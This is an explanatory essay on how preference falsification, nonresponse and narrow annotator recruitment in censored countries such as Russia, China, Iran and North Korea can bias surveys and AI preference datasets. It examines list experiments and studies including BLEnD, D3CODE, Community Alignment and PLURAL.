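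Preferences that depend on religion or politics would be much less reliable. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should fast while taking medication, and participants choose between a purely medical reply and one that also cites religious rulings. Suppose 80% of people who consider religion very important prefer the religious reply, compared with 20% of everyone else. If 22% of Iranians consider religion very important, as in GAMAAN's survey, 33% of the country would prefer that reply. If 69% do, as in the World Values Survey, 61% would prefer it.

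A developer would therefore train the chatbot to give opposite answers depending on which survey it believed.

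## Russia and China: whether respondents say what they think

The two Iranian surveys could disagree about religion because they reached different people, or because some people misled the interviewer. Even a perfectly representative sample gives a wrong result if respondents choose safe answers instead of honest ones. Timur Kuran, who wanted to explain the Soviet Union's rapid decline, used the term "preference falsification" for stating an opinion other than one's own in public or to an interviewer.

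Researchers have tried to measure it in Russia and China, mostly with questions about leaders, governments and the war in Ukraine.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without any of them having to reveal it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group might see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the control group averages 2.0 and the other group 2.6, the extra statement accounts for the difference, so about 60% agree with it. If 80% agree when asked directly, about 20% of people seem to be hiding their opinion.

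The method protects almost everyone, because an answer of "three" could refer to any three of the five statements. It does not protect a person who agrees with all five, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject all of.

The list experiment estimates are imprecise because each respondent's count combines the sensitive opinion with four others. With 1,000 respondents whose counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 3 points for a direct question. A world survey of 1,000 people would include 176 from China if it sampled countries in proportion to population, and a list experiment among those 176 would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

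People also tend to undercount when a list is longer, which survey researchers call artificial deflation. If the group with five statements overlooks a tenth of an item on average, its mean falls from 2.6 to 2.5 and the estimate from 60% to 50%. When the sensitive statement expresses support for a ruler, deflation produces the same result as preference falsification.

### Putin and Fidel Castro

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used lists of politicians to test Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. In January 2015, Russians who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference puts his support at 81%, close to the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly.

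When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, interviewing about 1,600 people face to face for each survey, the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. This increase alone does not show that fear had spread. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also used placebo lists, which replaced Putin with people whom Russians can safely dislike, such as Cuba's Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

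| Politician | Date | Support, asked directly | Support, from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Alexei Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 21–29 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 14–31 |

Russians had no obvious reason to lie about Castro, so most of the gap for him must come from the method. Careless answering alone can't explain the gap, because random counts would pull an estimate towards 50%, and two of Castro's estimates were far below that.

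Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough correction. In June 2022, this leaves 7 points of possible falsification on the lists of politicians (21 − 14) and none on a second type of list, which used statements about everyday life (29 − 31). Both differences have a margin of error of more than 12 points, so the data are compatible with 10 points of hidden opposition. The correction also assumes that people undercount equally for every politician, which Navalny's result makes doubtful. If people undercounted on his lists too, the jailed opposition leader was more popular than Russians admitted. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they do not rule out some falsification.

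Changes over time are easier to trust than levels, because a constant error cancels out. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points both on the direct question and on the list of historical leaders. If growing fear had caused the increase, the direct figure should have risen more. *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2026) uses surveys that two pollsters were conducting around the time of the invasion, and finds that the invasion increased both support for Putin and optimism about the future. Optimism is a less dangerous subject than the president, so this too suggests that some of the change was real, although frightened respondents might also exaggerate their optimism.

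### Support for the war

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online weeks into the invasion of Ukraine. They recruited respondents through Toloka, which now bars residents of Russia. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war. A list experiment, in which respondents say how many items on a list they support but not which ones, put support at an estimated 61%. According to RFE/RL, the list contained the war, same-sex marriage, restrictions on abortion and cash payments for the poor.

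In the Atlantic Council's *The reluctant consensus* (2024), the political scientist Maria Snegovaya cites this experiment and two others that found smaller gaps. She puts preference falsification about the war at 6 to 10 points. The true figure could be lower, since Castro's lists produced larger gaps even when respondents had nothing to fear. It could also be higher, because Frye and colleagues mention an online list experiment that exaggerated Putin's support instead of reducing it. None of the three experiments Snegovaya cites reduces majority support for the war to a minority.

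Some respondents also depart from the official line. Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в июле 2026 года* (2026) reports that most Russians still said they supported their armed forces' actions, but nearly two thirds favoured moving to peace talks. Half said the war was going well, and somewhat under a third said it was not.

### The people who refuse

A list experiment can reveal only the hidden opinions of people who take part. Refusals did not seem to be increasing in the first months of the war. ExtremeScan found no significant increase in March 2022 compared with 2021, and WAPOR's *Post-release #6* (2022) came to a similar conclusion.

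That changed after the autumn, when the government drafted men to fight. Zvonovsky and Khodykin (2024), in *Problem of Response Rates in Surveys on the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict*, analysed a Russian research foundation's telephone surveys. The table shows what happened when interviewers reached somebody eligible:

| Period | Finished | Broke off | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 83.6% |
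| First days of the war | 12.6% | 3.9% | 83.5% |
| March to September 2022 | 8.7% | 3.2% | 88.0% |
| During mobilisation | 12.2% | 4.5% | 83.3% |
| October 2022 to July 2023 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 93.3% |

The brief recovery during mobilisation may have come from shorter questionnaires, which took about 5 minutes instead of 12. Only one survey from before the war was available for comparison.

Other pollsters recorded smaller changes. At Levada, which visits people at home, refusals by the person selected rose from 10% of failed contacts in 2021 to 12% in 2022. They jumped by 8 points during mobilisation and then fell back. The state pollster VTsIOM, whose daily poll covers many subjects, needed 59 calls for each completed interview in January 2022 and 50 that December. Snegovaya's claim that most response rates had barely changed is therefore reasonable for Russian polling in general, but not for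 these telephone surveys about the war.

The fall in the response rate from 9.5% to 4.9% adds little error if the same kinds of people keep answering. By the bias identity, if people who answer are 10 points more supportive of the war than those who don't, the error grows only from 9.1 to 9.5 points. It would grow more if opponents of the war dropped out faster than supporters.

In an invented example, 95 of every 1,000 people contacted answer a survey, and 57 of them (60%) support the war. If 40% of the supporters and 60% of the others then stop answering, about 34 supporters and 15 others remain, and reported support rises to 69%. Nobody has changed their mind or lied, so a list experiment among the remaining 49 people would not detect the problem.

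It is hard to tell whether this happened. The mix of ages and sexes in the samples changed only slightly, but that doesn't show whether the mix of opinions about the war changed. People who hung up partway through offer a little more information because they had already answered some questions. In a survey just before mobilisation, the share of people who had hung up jumped from 18% to 29% at the first question about the war, which came about halfway through. They had given more "don't know" answers than other people, but their earlier answers did not otherwise differ. In recordings, people who declined to answer usually said they did not know enough about the subject.

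Zvonovsky and Khodykin conclude that most of these people probably had no firm opinion. That may be right, but anyone who hung up at the first war question had answered no questions about the war, and "I don't know enough" is also a safe way to avoid answering. People who refused at the start of the call answered no questions.

In 2022, Levada also recontacted people who had taken part in 2021. Neither their willingness to answer nor their opinions had changed significantly. This is good evidence that the invasion did not frighten off Levada's existing respondents. But Zvonovsky and Khodykin point out that political surveys were already sensitive in Russia in the 2010s. The most fearful people may therefore have been missing in 2021 too.

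### China: gaps from 4 to about 35 points

List experiments in China have produced very different results. The political scientist Wenfang Tang included one in a face-to-face national survey in 2012 and 2013 and found that respondents overstated their trust in the central government by only 4 percentage points. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online and found overstatement of 16 to 22 points. In an article the following year, they reported 25 points for confidence in the central government. Li, Shi and Zhu found overstatement of 28 points among the freelancers described earlier.

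In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2023) surveyed 1,602 people online in spring 2018, shortly after China abolished the limit on presidential terms. Other researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and about 2,000 in November 2020, with quotas for age, sex, income and province.

| Opinion | Year | Asked directly | From the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 2012–13 | 92% | 88% |
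| Trusts the central government | 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| Trusts the local government | 2018 | 72% | 67% |
| Supports removing the term limit | 2018 | 60% | 37% |
| Supports Xi Jinping | 2020 | about 94% | 65–70% |
| Thinks China's system of government is best | 2020 | 85–89% | just over 50% |

Fear may have grown over these years, but the surveys also differed in other ways. Tang's respondents sat opposite an interviewer, and people in such surveys sometimes count the list items on their fingers, which can reveal their answers. The gap he found may be small partly because people were cautious on the list too.

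Nicholson and Huang's estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%, which includes the result from asking directly. Their finding about the term limit is firmer, although it leaves out people who chose "neither support nor oppose". Fewer than half of those people supported the change in the list experiment, so many seem to have used the neutral answer to hide opposition.

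Artificial deflation could account for part of the 2020 gaps, since some of Castro's were as large. But deflation lowers list estimates, so it can't explain why the same surveys found more fear of protesting on the list than in direct answers. Asked directly, only 8% of the people unwilling to protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as their reason. On the list, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

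In World Values Survey data, people in most authoritarian countries skip questions about their government hardly more often than people in democracies do, after adjusting for how often they skip harmless questions. China is one of the clearest exceptions. People there who skip these questions are more likely to be older, rural, less educated and outside the Communist Party.

Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, who are also common on Chinese online panels. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust, while those with low incomes did not. Perhaps people with less education or status tend to avoid political questions, while those with more to lose give the approved answer. If so, a panel with very few blank answers could still have many dishonest ones.

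### Which AI questions are sensitive

All these experiments are about politics, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The riskiest AI questions are probably those that ask people to judge the state, such as whether the police should use AI to track protesters, whether chatbots should censor their answers, or who should control the technology. Pollsters seem to treat some of these as sensitive, since Edelman left its question about government leaders out of the Chinese survey. People have much less reason to hide whether they find a chatbot polite or its replies too long.

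General questions about trust in AI fall somewhere in between. The Chinese government promotes AI, which makes enthusiasm the safe answer, but few people would expect trouble for calling a chatbot useless. The political results can at least suggest how much caution might have added to Edelman's 87% for trust in AI in China, against 32% in the United States:

| If Chinese people overstate trust in AI as much as they overstated... | Chinese trust in AI |
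|---|---|
| trust in local government (5 points) | 82% |
| trust in the central government (14 points) | 73% |
| belief that China's system is best (about 35 points) | 52% |

Even the last figure, which is based on assuming an implausible amount of fear about giving an honest opinion of a consumer product, is 20 points above the American one, so dishonest answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

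Comparing chatbot replies is more sensitive on some subjects than on others. A woman in Chengdu can safely say which of two dumpling recipes is easier to follow. But suppose she sees two replies to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, one that describes it and one that changes the subject. If she has registered under her real name, choosing the first reply is a political act. If she and others like her choose the second out of caution, the developer will train its model to be evasive and believe that Chinese users prefer evasion.

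People also hold back for reasons other than fear of the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, describes people withholding their views because they fear other citizens' disapproval. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might hide it from an interviewer for the same reason, whether in China or in a democracy.

Researchers could test this by putting a sensitive statement, such as "Chatbots should answer questions about subjects the authorities restrict", in one list and a harmless one, such as "Chatbots should give shorter answers", in a placebo list. If people's answers to direct questions differed from the list results much more for the sensitive statement than for the harmless one, caution would be the likely reason. With about 3,000 people per list, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 10 points. In China, a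 foreign team would probably struggle to get the sensitive statement approved.

### When two biased surveys agree

Caution and selection also affect each other. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan online in November 2023. He reminded some of them that the government might be able to see what they did online, and assured others that encryption protected their answers.

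The reminder reduced the share of sensitive questions that people answered by 3.3 points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. The assurance of privacy made no detectable difference, so a reassuring consent form may not help researchers get more answers. Karpa measured skipped questions, not false answers. But his results suggest that the people easiest to reach through a foreign website may also be the most likely to skip sensitive questions when they feel watched.

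Suppose that half the adults in a censored country want AI systems to refuse to help the police identify protesters. Four invented surveys ask about it:

| Survey | Error from who answers | Error from caution | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign website, reached by VPN, whose respondents feel safe | +20 | 0 | 70% |
| The same website after a wave of arrests | +20 | −20 | 50% |
| Domestic online panel | −5 | −15 | 30% |
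| Face-to-face interviews | 0 | −20 | 30% |

The panel and the interviewers produce the same estimate, which is 20 points too low. The only correct result comes from a survey with two large errors that happen to cancel out. Anyone who compared the website's two results would also conclude that support had fallen by 20 points, although nobody had changed their mind.

Snegovaya defends Russian polls partly on the grounds that online, telephone and face-to-face surveys give similar results. This agreement is evidence against errors specific to one method, such as interviewer dishonesty, but much weaker evidence against fear of the state, which can affect all three. The same limitation applies in China, where online panels and Gallup's interviewers both found that roughly 10% of people were negative about AI. If that question were as sensitive as trust in the central government, the true share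 could be about 24%, and the results would still agree.

In Iran, a telephone poll is likely to understate opposition to the state's religious rules, while a poll spread by an exile-run group is likely to overstate it. Both found majorities against enforcing the headscarf. This is stronger evidence than identical results from two telephone polls, which would be likely to err in the same direction.

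## BLEnD and D3CODE: recruiting annotators country by country

Researchers can't correct for caution or selection if nobody from a country takes part. Some teams set a target for each country and recruit participants on their own where the usual platform has none. BLEnD and D3CODE, both from 2024, are early examples of recruiting country by country.

BLEnD tests what language models know about daily life in 16 countries and regions, including China, Iran, North Korea and Ethiopia. To build it, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked at least two people from each place to write questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. People from each place answered in their own language, normally with five answers per question.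 A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs.

BLEnD measures knowledge of customs, not preferences about AI. For example, four of the five North Korean respondents named tofu rice as a popular street food. A model could give the same answer and still be too blunt or too evasive for North Korean users, and BLEnD would not detect the problem.

The difference also affects how many respondents a study needs. A handful may be enough to establish which foreign languages a country's schools teach, because each person is reporting on what many people do. A respondent's view of how a chatbot should behave is only her own, so a study of those views needs more people.

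### Who answered for China, Iran and North Korea

Myung and colleagues used Prolific for eight countries, including China and Iran. They could not find suitable people on crowdwork platforms for the other eight places, so they recruited five people directly for each. They required respondents to have spent more than half their lives in the country, but relaxed this rule for North Korea because so few people were available.

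| | China | Iran | North Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Prolific | Prolific | direct | Prolific |
| Respondents | 59 | 50 | 5 | 119 |
| Had lived there all their lives | 1 | 4 | 0 | 90 |
| Aged under 30 | 64% | 48% | 0% | 13% |
| Had at least a bachelor's degree | 90% | 84% | 80% | 65% |

Only one of the 59 Chinese respondents had never lived outside China. Some of the others may have moved back, but Prolific does not normally register residents of China or Iran, so most were probably emigrants. More than half of the Chinese group had a master's degree or a doctorate. Indonesia is also missing from Prolific's list, and only 5% of its respondents had never lived abroad. In the five countries on the list, the share was between 55% and 86%. BLEnD's Chinese and Iranian answers therefore seem to come mostly from emigrants, like those who appeared in PRISM by accident.

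The North Korean respondents were four women and one man, all in their forties or fifties. They were presumably defectors living in South Korea, where the university that led the study is based. BLEnD reports the share of their lives they had spent in North Korea, but not when they left. Three had spent less than half their lives there, so at their ages they must have lived elsewhere for more than 20 years. If they left only once, they had left by about 2004. Another had been away for roughly 16 to 30 years, and only one for 12 years or less.

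BLEnD's questions are in the present tense, so a model that correctly described North Korea today could lose points for disagreeing with people who remember the 1990s. That probably explains only a small part of the models' poor results on North Korea, where they averaged 42%, compared with 51% on Iran and 79% on the United States. Even a respondent who left long ago would notice many of GPT-4's mistakes. Reviewers examined a sample of its wrong answers about North Korea and found that most described South Korean life and 18% used words that only South Koreans use.

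### D3CODE's opinions about offensive language

D3CODE is closer to an AI preference study because it asks for people's own judgments on a subject relevant to training chatbots. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 40 social media comments each, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity.

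The censored countries in D3CODE were the United Arab Emirates (234 people), Egypt (225), Vietnam (221) and China (176). The study did not include Iran, Russia or North Korea. The public data files from Davani and colleagues list raters by country of residence, so the Chinese participants apparently lived in China, unlike most of BLEnD's Chinese participants.

The D3CODE researchers, most of them at Google, recruited everyone through a single platform rather than through personal contacts. They aimed for at least 500 people per region and 100 per country, but found only 43 in South Korea, a quarter of the number in China. How hard a country is to reach evidently depends on the recruitment platform as well as on censorship.

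All the comments were in English, and participants had to rate their own English reading and writing as "high". The recruitment criteria also covered residence, gender and age, but not the device people used. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may not represent their regions. The researchers wanted to show how biases enter AI systems when companies hire English speakers around the world to label English text.

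D3CODE grouped China, Vietnam, Japan and South Korea into a region called the "Sinosphere". Nearly three quarters of the region's 540 participants lived in the two censored countries, China and Vietnam, whereas the "East Asia" group in Anthropic's interviews probably included nobody from a censored country. The Sinosphere's average offensiveness score was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, but this average hides a large difference within the region. China's average was below 0.6, the lowest of any country, and without China the region would have averaged about 0.9.

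Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the low score reflects Chinese norms or an unusual group of raters. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, and only 14% were under 30, compared with 72% in Vietnam. The main regional differences remained when the researchers left China out. Participants from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find less language offensive, but this link was statistically significant only without the Chinese data.

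The study also shows why five people per country are too few for questions of opinion. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between countries for only 2.9%. Averaging the ratings of several randomly chosen people divides the individual variance by the number of people. With five people per country it falls to 7.9%, so a ranking of countries would mostly reflect which five people the researchers picked in each. It equals the country variance at about 14 people (39.5 ÷ 2.9) and falls to 0.2% with 176.

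### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Later teams have often worked with even fewer people per country. The most careful recruitment was for LENS, a test of 1,765 questions about North Korea. *North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, and two members of its team had also worked on BLEnD. The team ruled out crowdsourcing because North Korean defectors are a small and sensitive group. Instead, a community liaison shared the recruitment announcement among defectors, and the researchers screened the volunteers.

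Two former North Korean teachers checked the wording of mathematics and science questions. A teacher compared two North Korean versions of a question and chose the more natural one or rejected both. Years abroad matter less for this task, and a South Korean could not easily do it.

Another 675 questions, on subjects such as free expression, punishment, health care and religion, have one correct answer for South Korea and another for North Korea. The researchers chose North Korean answers that reflect what ordinary residents experience rather than what the state claims. They based the questions on South Korean publications, mainly a white paper on human rights, and two defectors reviewed the North Korean answers.

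That review is a weaker check than it seems, because South Korean reports on human rights in the North rely heavily on testimony from defectors, who may have had worse experiences with the police than people who stayed. If so, the white paper and the reviewers could share the same error. For comparison, *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) had two bilingual annotators and a North Korea expert judge whether models' statements about the country were true. This method suits factual claims, but not questions of taste, which experts can't answer on North Koreans' behalf.

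For China, Russia and Vietnam, researchers often recruit people near their own universities and laboratories. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of models' abilities across languages and cultures, relied on 15 volunteers from universities and industrial research labs. Two Chinese volunteers covered Chinese, and one person each covered Vietnamese, Russian and Belarusian. Chinese volunteers also covered Korean, Japanese, Spanish and English, so China had more influence on this dataset than its democratic neighbours did. The volunteer who covered Japanese had studied the language for ten years but had lived in Japan for only one.

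*Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025), which tests models with word-grouping puzzles, did better at including people without a university education. All four of its Chinese annotators were born and raised in China, and two had not been to university, though both annotators from Egypt had. The researchers also asked Baidu's chatbot for words to use in some easy Chinese puzzles and checked its suggestions by hand. This is harmless for a list of common animals, but asking a chatbot would not reveal what Chinese people want from one.

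*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) comes closer to studying preferences about AI, since its annotators judged the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers recruited six people from China through social media, including two licensed counsellors and two PhD researchers. At least one was living in the United States. Their training qualifies them to spot dangerous advice, but patients in China might want something different from the same conversations.

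### How one social circle becomes a country

Researchers who recruit through contacts tend to find people like themselves. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), annotators needed only a high school diploma and good English, but all ten had university degrees, and three had a doctorate or postdoctoral experience. Most annotators for *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, were students at local universities. *Jury Duty* (2026) recruited ten people aged 24 to 30 through university social media groups.

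The same thing seems to have happened in BLEnD. All five respondents for Azerbaijan were under 30, had lived abroad and had spent at least 70% of their lives in Azerbaijan. Four had finished high school but not university, which would fit undergraduates studying abroad. All five respondents for Ethiopia were men, four with master's degrees, and they answered the questions about family life for the whole country. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some countries' respondents came from a single locality.

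Recruiting through personal contacts can skew the answers to a question about preferences. Suppose a researcher in Berlin needs five people from a censored country to compare two chatbot replies to a worried patient, one blunt and one gentle. She writes to a former classmate, who asks four friends from the same medical school. In the country, 40% of people prefer the blunt reply, compared with 90% of the classmate's friends and colleagues.

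| Chance that... | Five people picked at random from the country | Five people from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| most of them prefer the blunt reply | 32% | 99% |
| all five give the same answer | 9% | 59% |

The dataset would almost certainly record that people in the country prefer bluntness, although most of them prefer the gentle reply. It would also look more reliable than a random sample, because researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data.

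Researchers could reduce the problem by starting with several people who don't know each other, such as a teacher in a provincial town, a factory worker and a pensioner, and accepting only one or two referrals from each. This would also help them find people who speak no English. They still couldn't use the sample to estimate a national percentage, but if all the groups disliked the same reply, the dislike probably wouldn't just reflect the taste of one social circle.

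### Risk to participants

Direct recruitment also makes participants easier to identify. A researcher using a crowdwork platform may know a participant only by a number, but a friend who passes on an invitation knows who received it, and messages from a foreign university may remain on both their phones. Identifying a defector also endangers relatives in North Korea, whom the state can punish.

Park and colleagues described the risks to participants in writing before asking for consent, and they disclose no identifying information. Myung and colleagues also had approval from their university's ethics board, and they left annotators who wanted to stay anonymous out of their acknowledgements. But their demographic tables give the sex, age bracket, education and share of life spent in the home country for groups of only five people. Readers need these details to judge the sample, but in a small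 exile community they could help someone work out who took part.

Platform studies have this problem too. Davani and colleagues set no quota for non-binary raters because asking people whether they are non-binary is unsafe in many countries, but they kept the answer as an option. One participant in Egypt and 11 in Vietnam chose it. The public file has no names, but it lists each rater's gender next to their age, country and social status. Many of the comments they rated mentioned religion or sexual orientation. An Egyptian who doubted the promise of anonymity would have had reason to rate an insult to religion as very offensive, whatever she thought of it.

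## Community Alignment and PLURAL: leaving censored countries out, or using older face-to-face surveys

BLEnD and D3CODE recruited people country by country, but sometimes found only five people in a country, or a group whose unusual answers nobody could explain. Two larger projects avoided recruiting in censored countries. Meta's Community Alignment collected preferences in five countries where polling companies can work freely. PLURAL, from Cornell University, reused answers that interviewers had collected years earlier, including in China and Russia, and had language models turn them into preferences about chatbot replies.

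### Fifteen thousand people in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how much people disagree about what a chatbot should say. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or help talking to their mother, and picked the best of four replies to each.

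One of the four replies expressed values towards one end of a scale, one towards the other end, and one a balance of the two. The fourth was the default reply from Meta's Llama model. Most requests used one of two scales that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones, and the second from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (personal autonomy and diversity).

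People disagreed widely within every country, but the countries hardly differed from one another. The average person was near the middle of both scales, though many people preferred each of the four combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies. The models' scores covered only 41% of people's scores.

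That 41% excludes cases where people chose the default Llama reply, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Many people evidently liked the default reply, perhaps for its style. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression values, though many in each country still favoured survival values.

The study also found that a model's replies to the same prompt often vary too little in their values, which better recruitment can't fix. When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. The same problem could arise with censored subjects. If all four replies to a question about Tiananmen avoid the subject, participants can't choose a frank reply even if they aren't afraid to.

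### What "nationally representative" covers

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say that each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and that the United States sample was also representative by race. Few AI preference studies match on education, and doing so should remove some of the error that affects the Chinese panels. But they do not mention income, internet use, or urban and rural residence in the footnote.

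Participants in the Indian sample could read the replies in Hindi or English, and half preferred English. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten spoke English at all. The sample may have matched the country on all four traits and still included far too many English speakers.

For the released dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues separately recruited 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling company, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators chatted with a model and chose between its replies, producing 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. But the instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the company could check their work.

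In India, 69% of these annotators were men and about 82% had completed some form of post-secondary education. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call. The researchers selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance the group by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. The nationally representative sample of 15,000 people comes from the YouGov survey, not this dataset.

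The researchers do not explain in their description of the recruitment why they chose these five countries. Freedom House rated none of them Not Free in 2025. Leaving China and Iran out entirely at least makes the gap obvious to anyone who reads the list of countries. A gap like this is harder to see in Global Dialogues, which can fill a region's quota with people from neighbouring countries.

The YouGov survey would be easier to repeat in a censored country than the dataset, because survey participants chose between prewritten replies and did not need access to a foreign chatbot. The dataset's annotators needed a live connection to a model. Ipsos and Edelman have shown that online panels can reach people in mainland China, though a foreign sponsor might need official approval for some questions.

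### From survey answers to chatbot preferences

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already used international surveys to test a language model. Their GlobalOpinionQA, published in 2023, is a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's international polls. They measured how closely the model's answers matched those of people in each country.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, report that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model in that earlier study closer to speakers of those languages. In their own tests of eight models, prompting in Chinese raised average agreement with Chinese respondents from 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, agreed more with Americans (0.90) than with Chinese people (0.82) when asked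 in English.

Tests like these score a model by how closely it matches the survey answers. If Chinese respondents gave cautious answers to an interviewer, a model that imitates their caution scores higher.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used survey answers as training material. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The combined file, EVS/WVS (2024), covers 2017 to 2022.

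The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the groups about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped groups about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal faith and habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on about 80% of them. After discussing the rest, they kept 41 of the 59 groups.

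From each of 20 countries they drew 100 respondents, matching the population by sex, age and education. A language model then processed each respondent in two stages:

1. The model received the person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It invented five situations in which such a person might ask a chatbot for advice, and wrote a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one the person would like less.
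2. A second prompt expanded each short reply into a full chatbot answer that took the same position.

The researchers chose randomly among three models for this work, GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. All the text is in English. The researchers report roughly 500,000 examples, though the procedure should produce 410,000 (20 × 100 × 41 × 5).

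The number of examples is a poor guide to precision. The roughly 20,000 examples from China come from only 100 people, so the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 10 points. The survey included 3,036 people in China, and using all of them would reduce the margin to about 2 points, or somewhat more because interviewers worked in clusters of nearby homes.

The 20 countries include China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, all of which Freedom House has rated Not Free for years. Agarwal and colleagues started with five countries chosen for testing and drew the other 15 at random from groups of culturally similar countries. According to EVS/WVS, the survey also covers Iran, Vietnam, Egypt, Pakistan and Myanmar, which were not drawn but could be added with the same procedure.

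### An answer about strikes

In one of PLURAL's published examples, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike for safer conditions after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it because the worker could be fired, and suggests complaining through official channels instead.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never do so. A Chinese respondent could say "never" because she thinks strikes are wrong, because she is afraid of the police, or because a stranger is writing down her answer. Her answer doesn't show which reason applies, so the language model would write the same kind of reply in each case and label it as the one she prefers.

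A chatbot trained on enough of these examples would discourage Chinese workers from striking, and its developer could describe this as respect for Chinese values. Agarwal and colleagues say they preserve values exactly as the survey recorded them, including support for bribery or for giving men priority in jobs, and leave others to decide what to do with them. That decision is harder if nobody knows whether people believed their answers or gave them out of fear.

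### How well the generated data works

All of PLURAL's tests use India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so none covers a country with China's or Russia's level of censorship.

Agarwal and colleagues first checked whether differences between countries survive the conversion. They trained a simple program to guess which of the five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the generated replies, compared with 20% for random guessing. The conversion roughly doubled the program's error rate but kept much of the information about which country a respondent came from.

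Some of the remaining information may not come from the respondents. The generated situations mention Brazilian job sites and villages in Zimbabwe, so the language model often had information about the country and could have added its own assumptions about the people there. The researchers compared only the difference between each preferred and less preferred reply, which should cancel out place names but not stereotypes about what people prefer. They read 50 examples and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers, despite occasional mistakes such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

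The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each country to see whether a chatbot could learn from the data. They gave each copy 900 dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should depend on performance, and another model scored its answers on nine cultural traits. The target scores came from GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

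Real survey answers seem to matter. Examples based on invented Indian characters reduced the error by 7.0%, while the same number of examples from PLURAL, which are based on survey respondents, reduced it by 18.1%.

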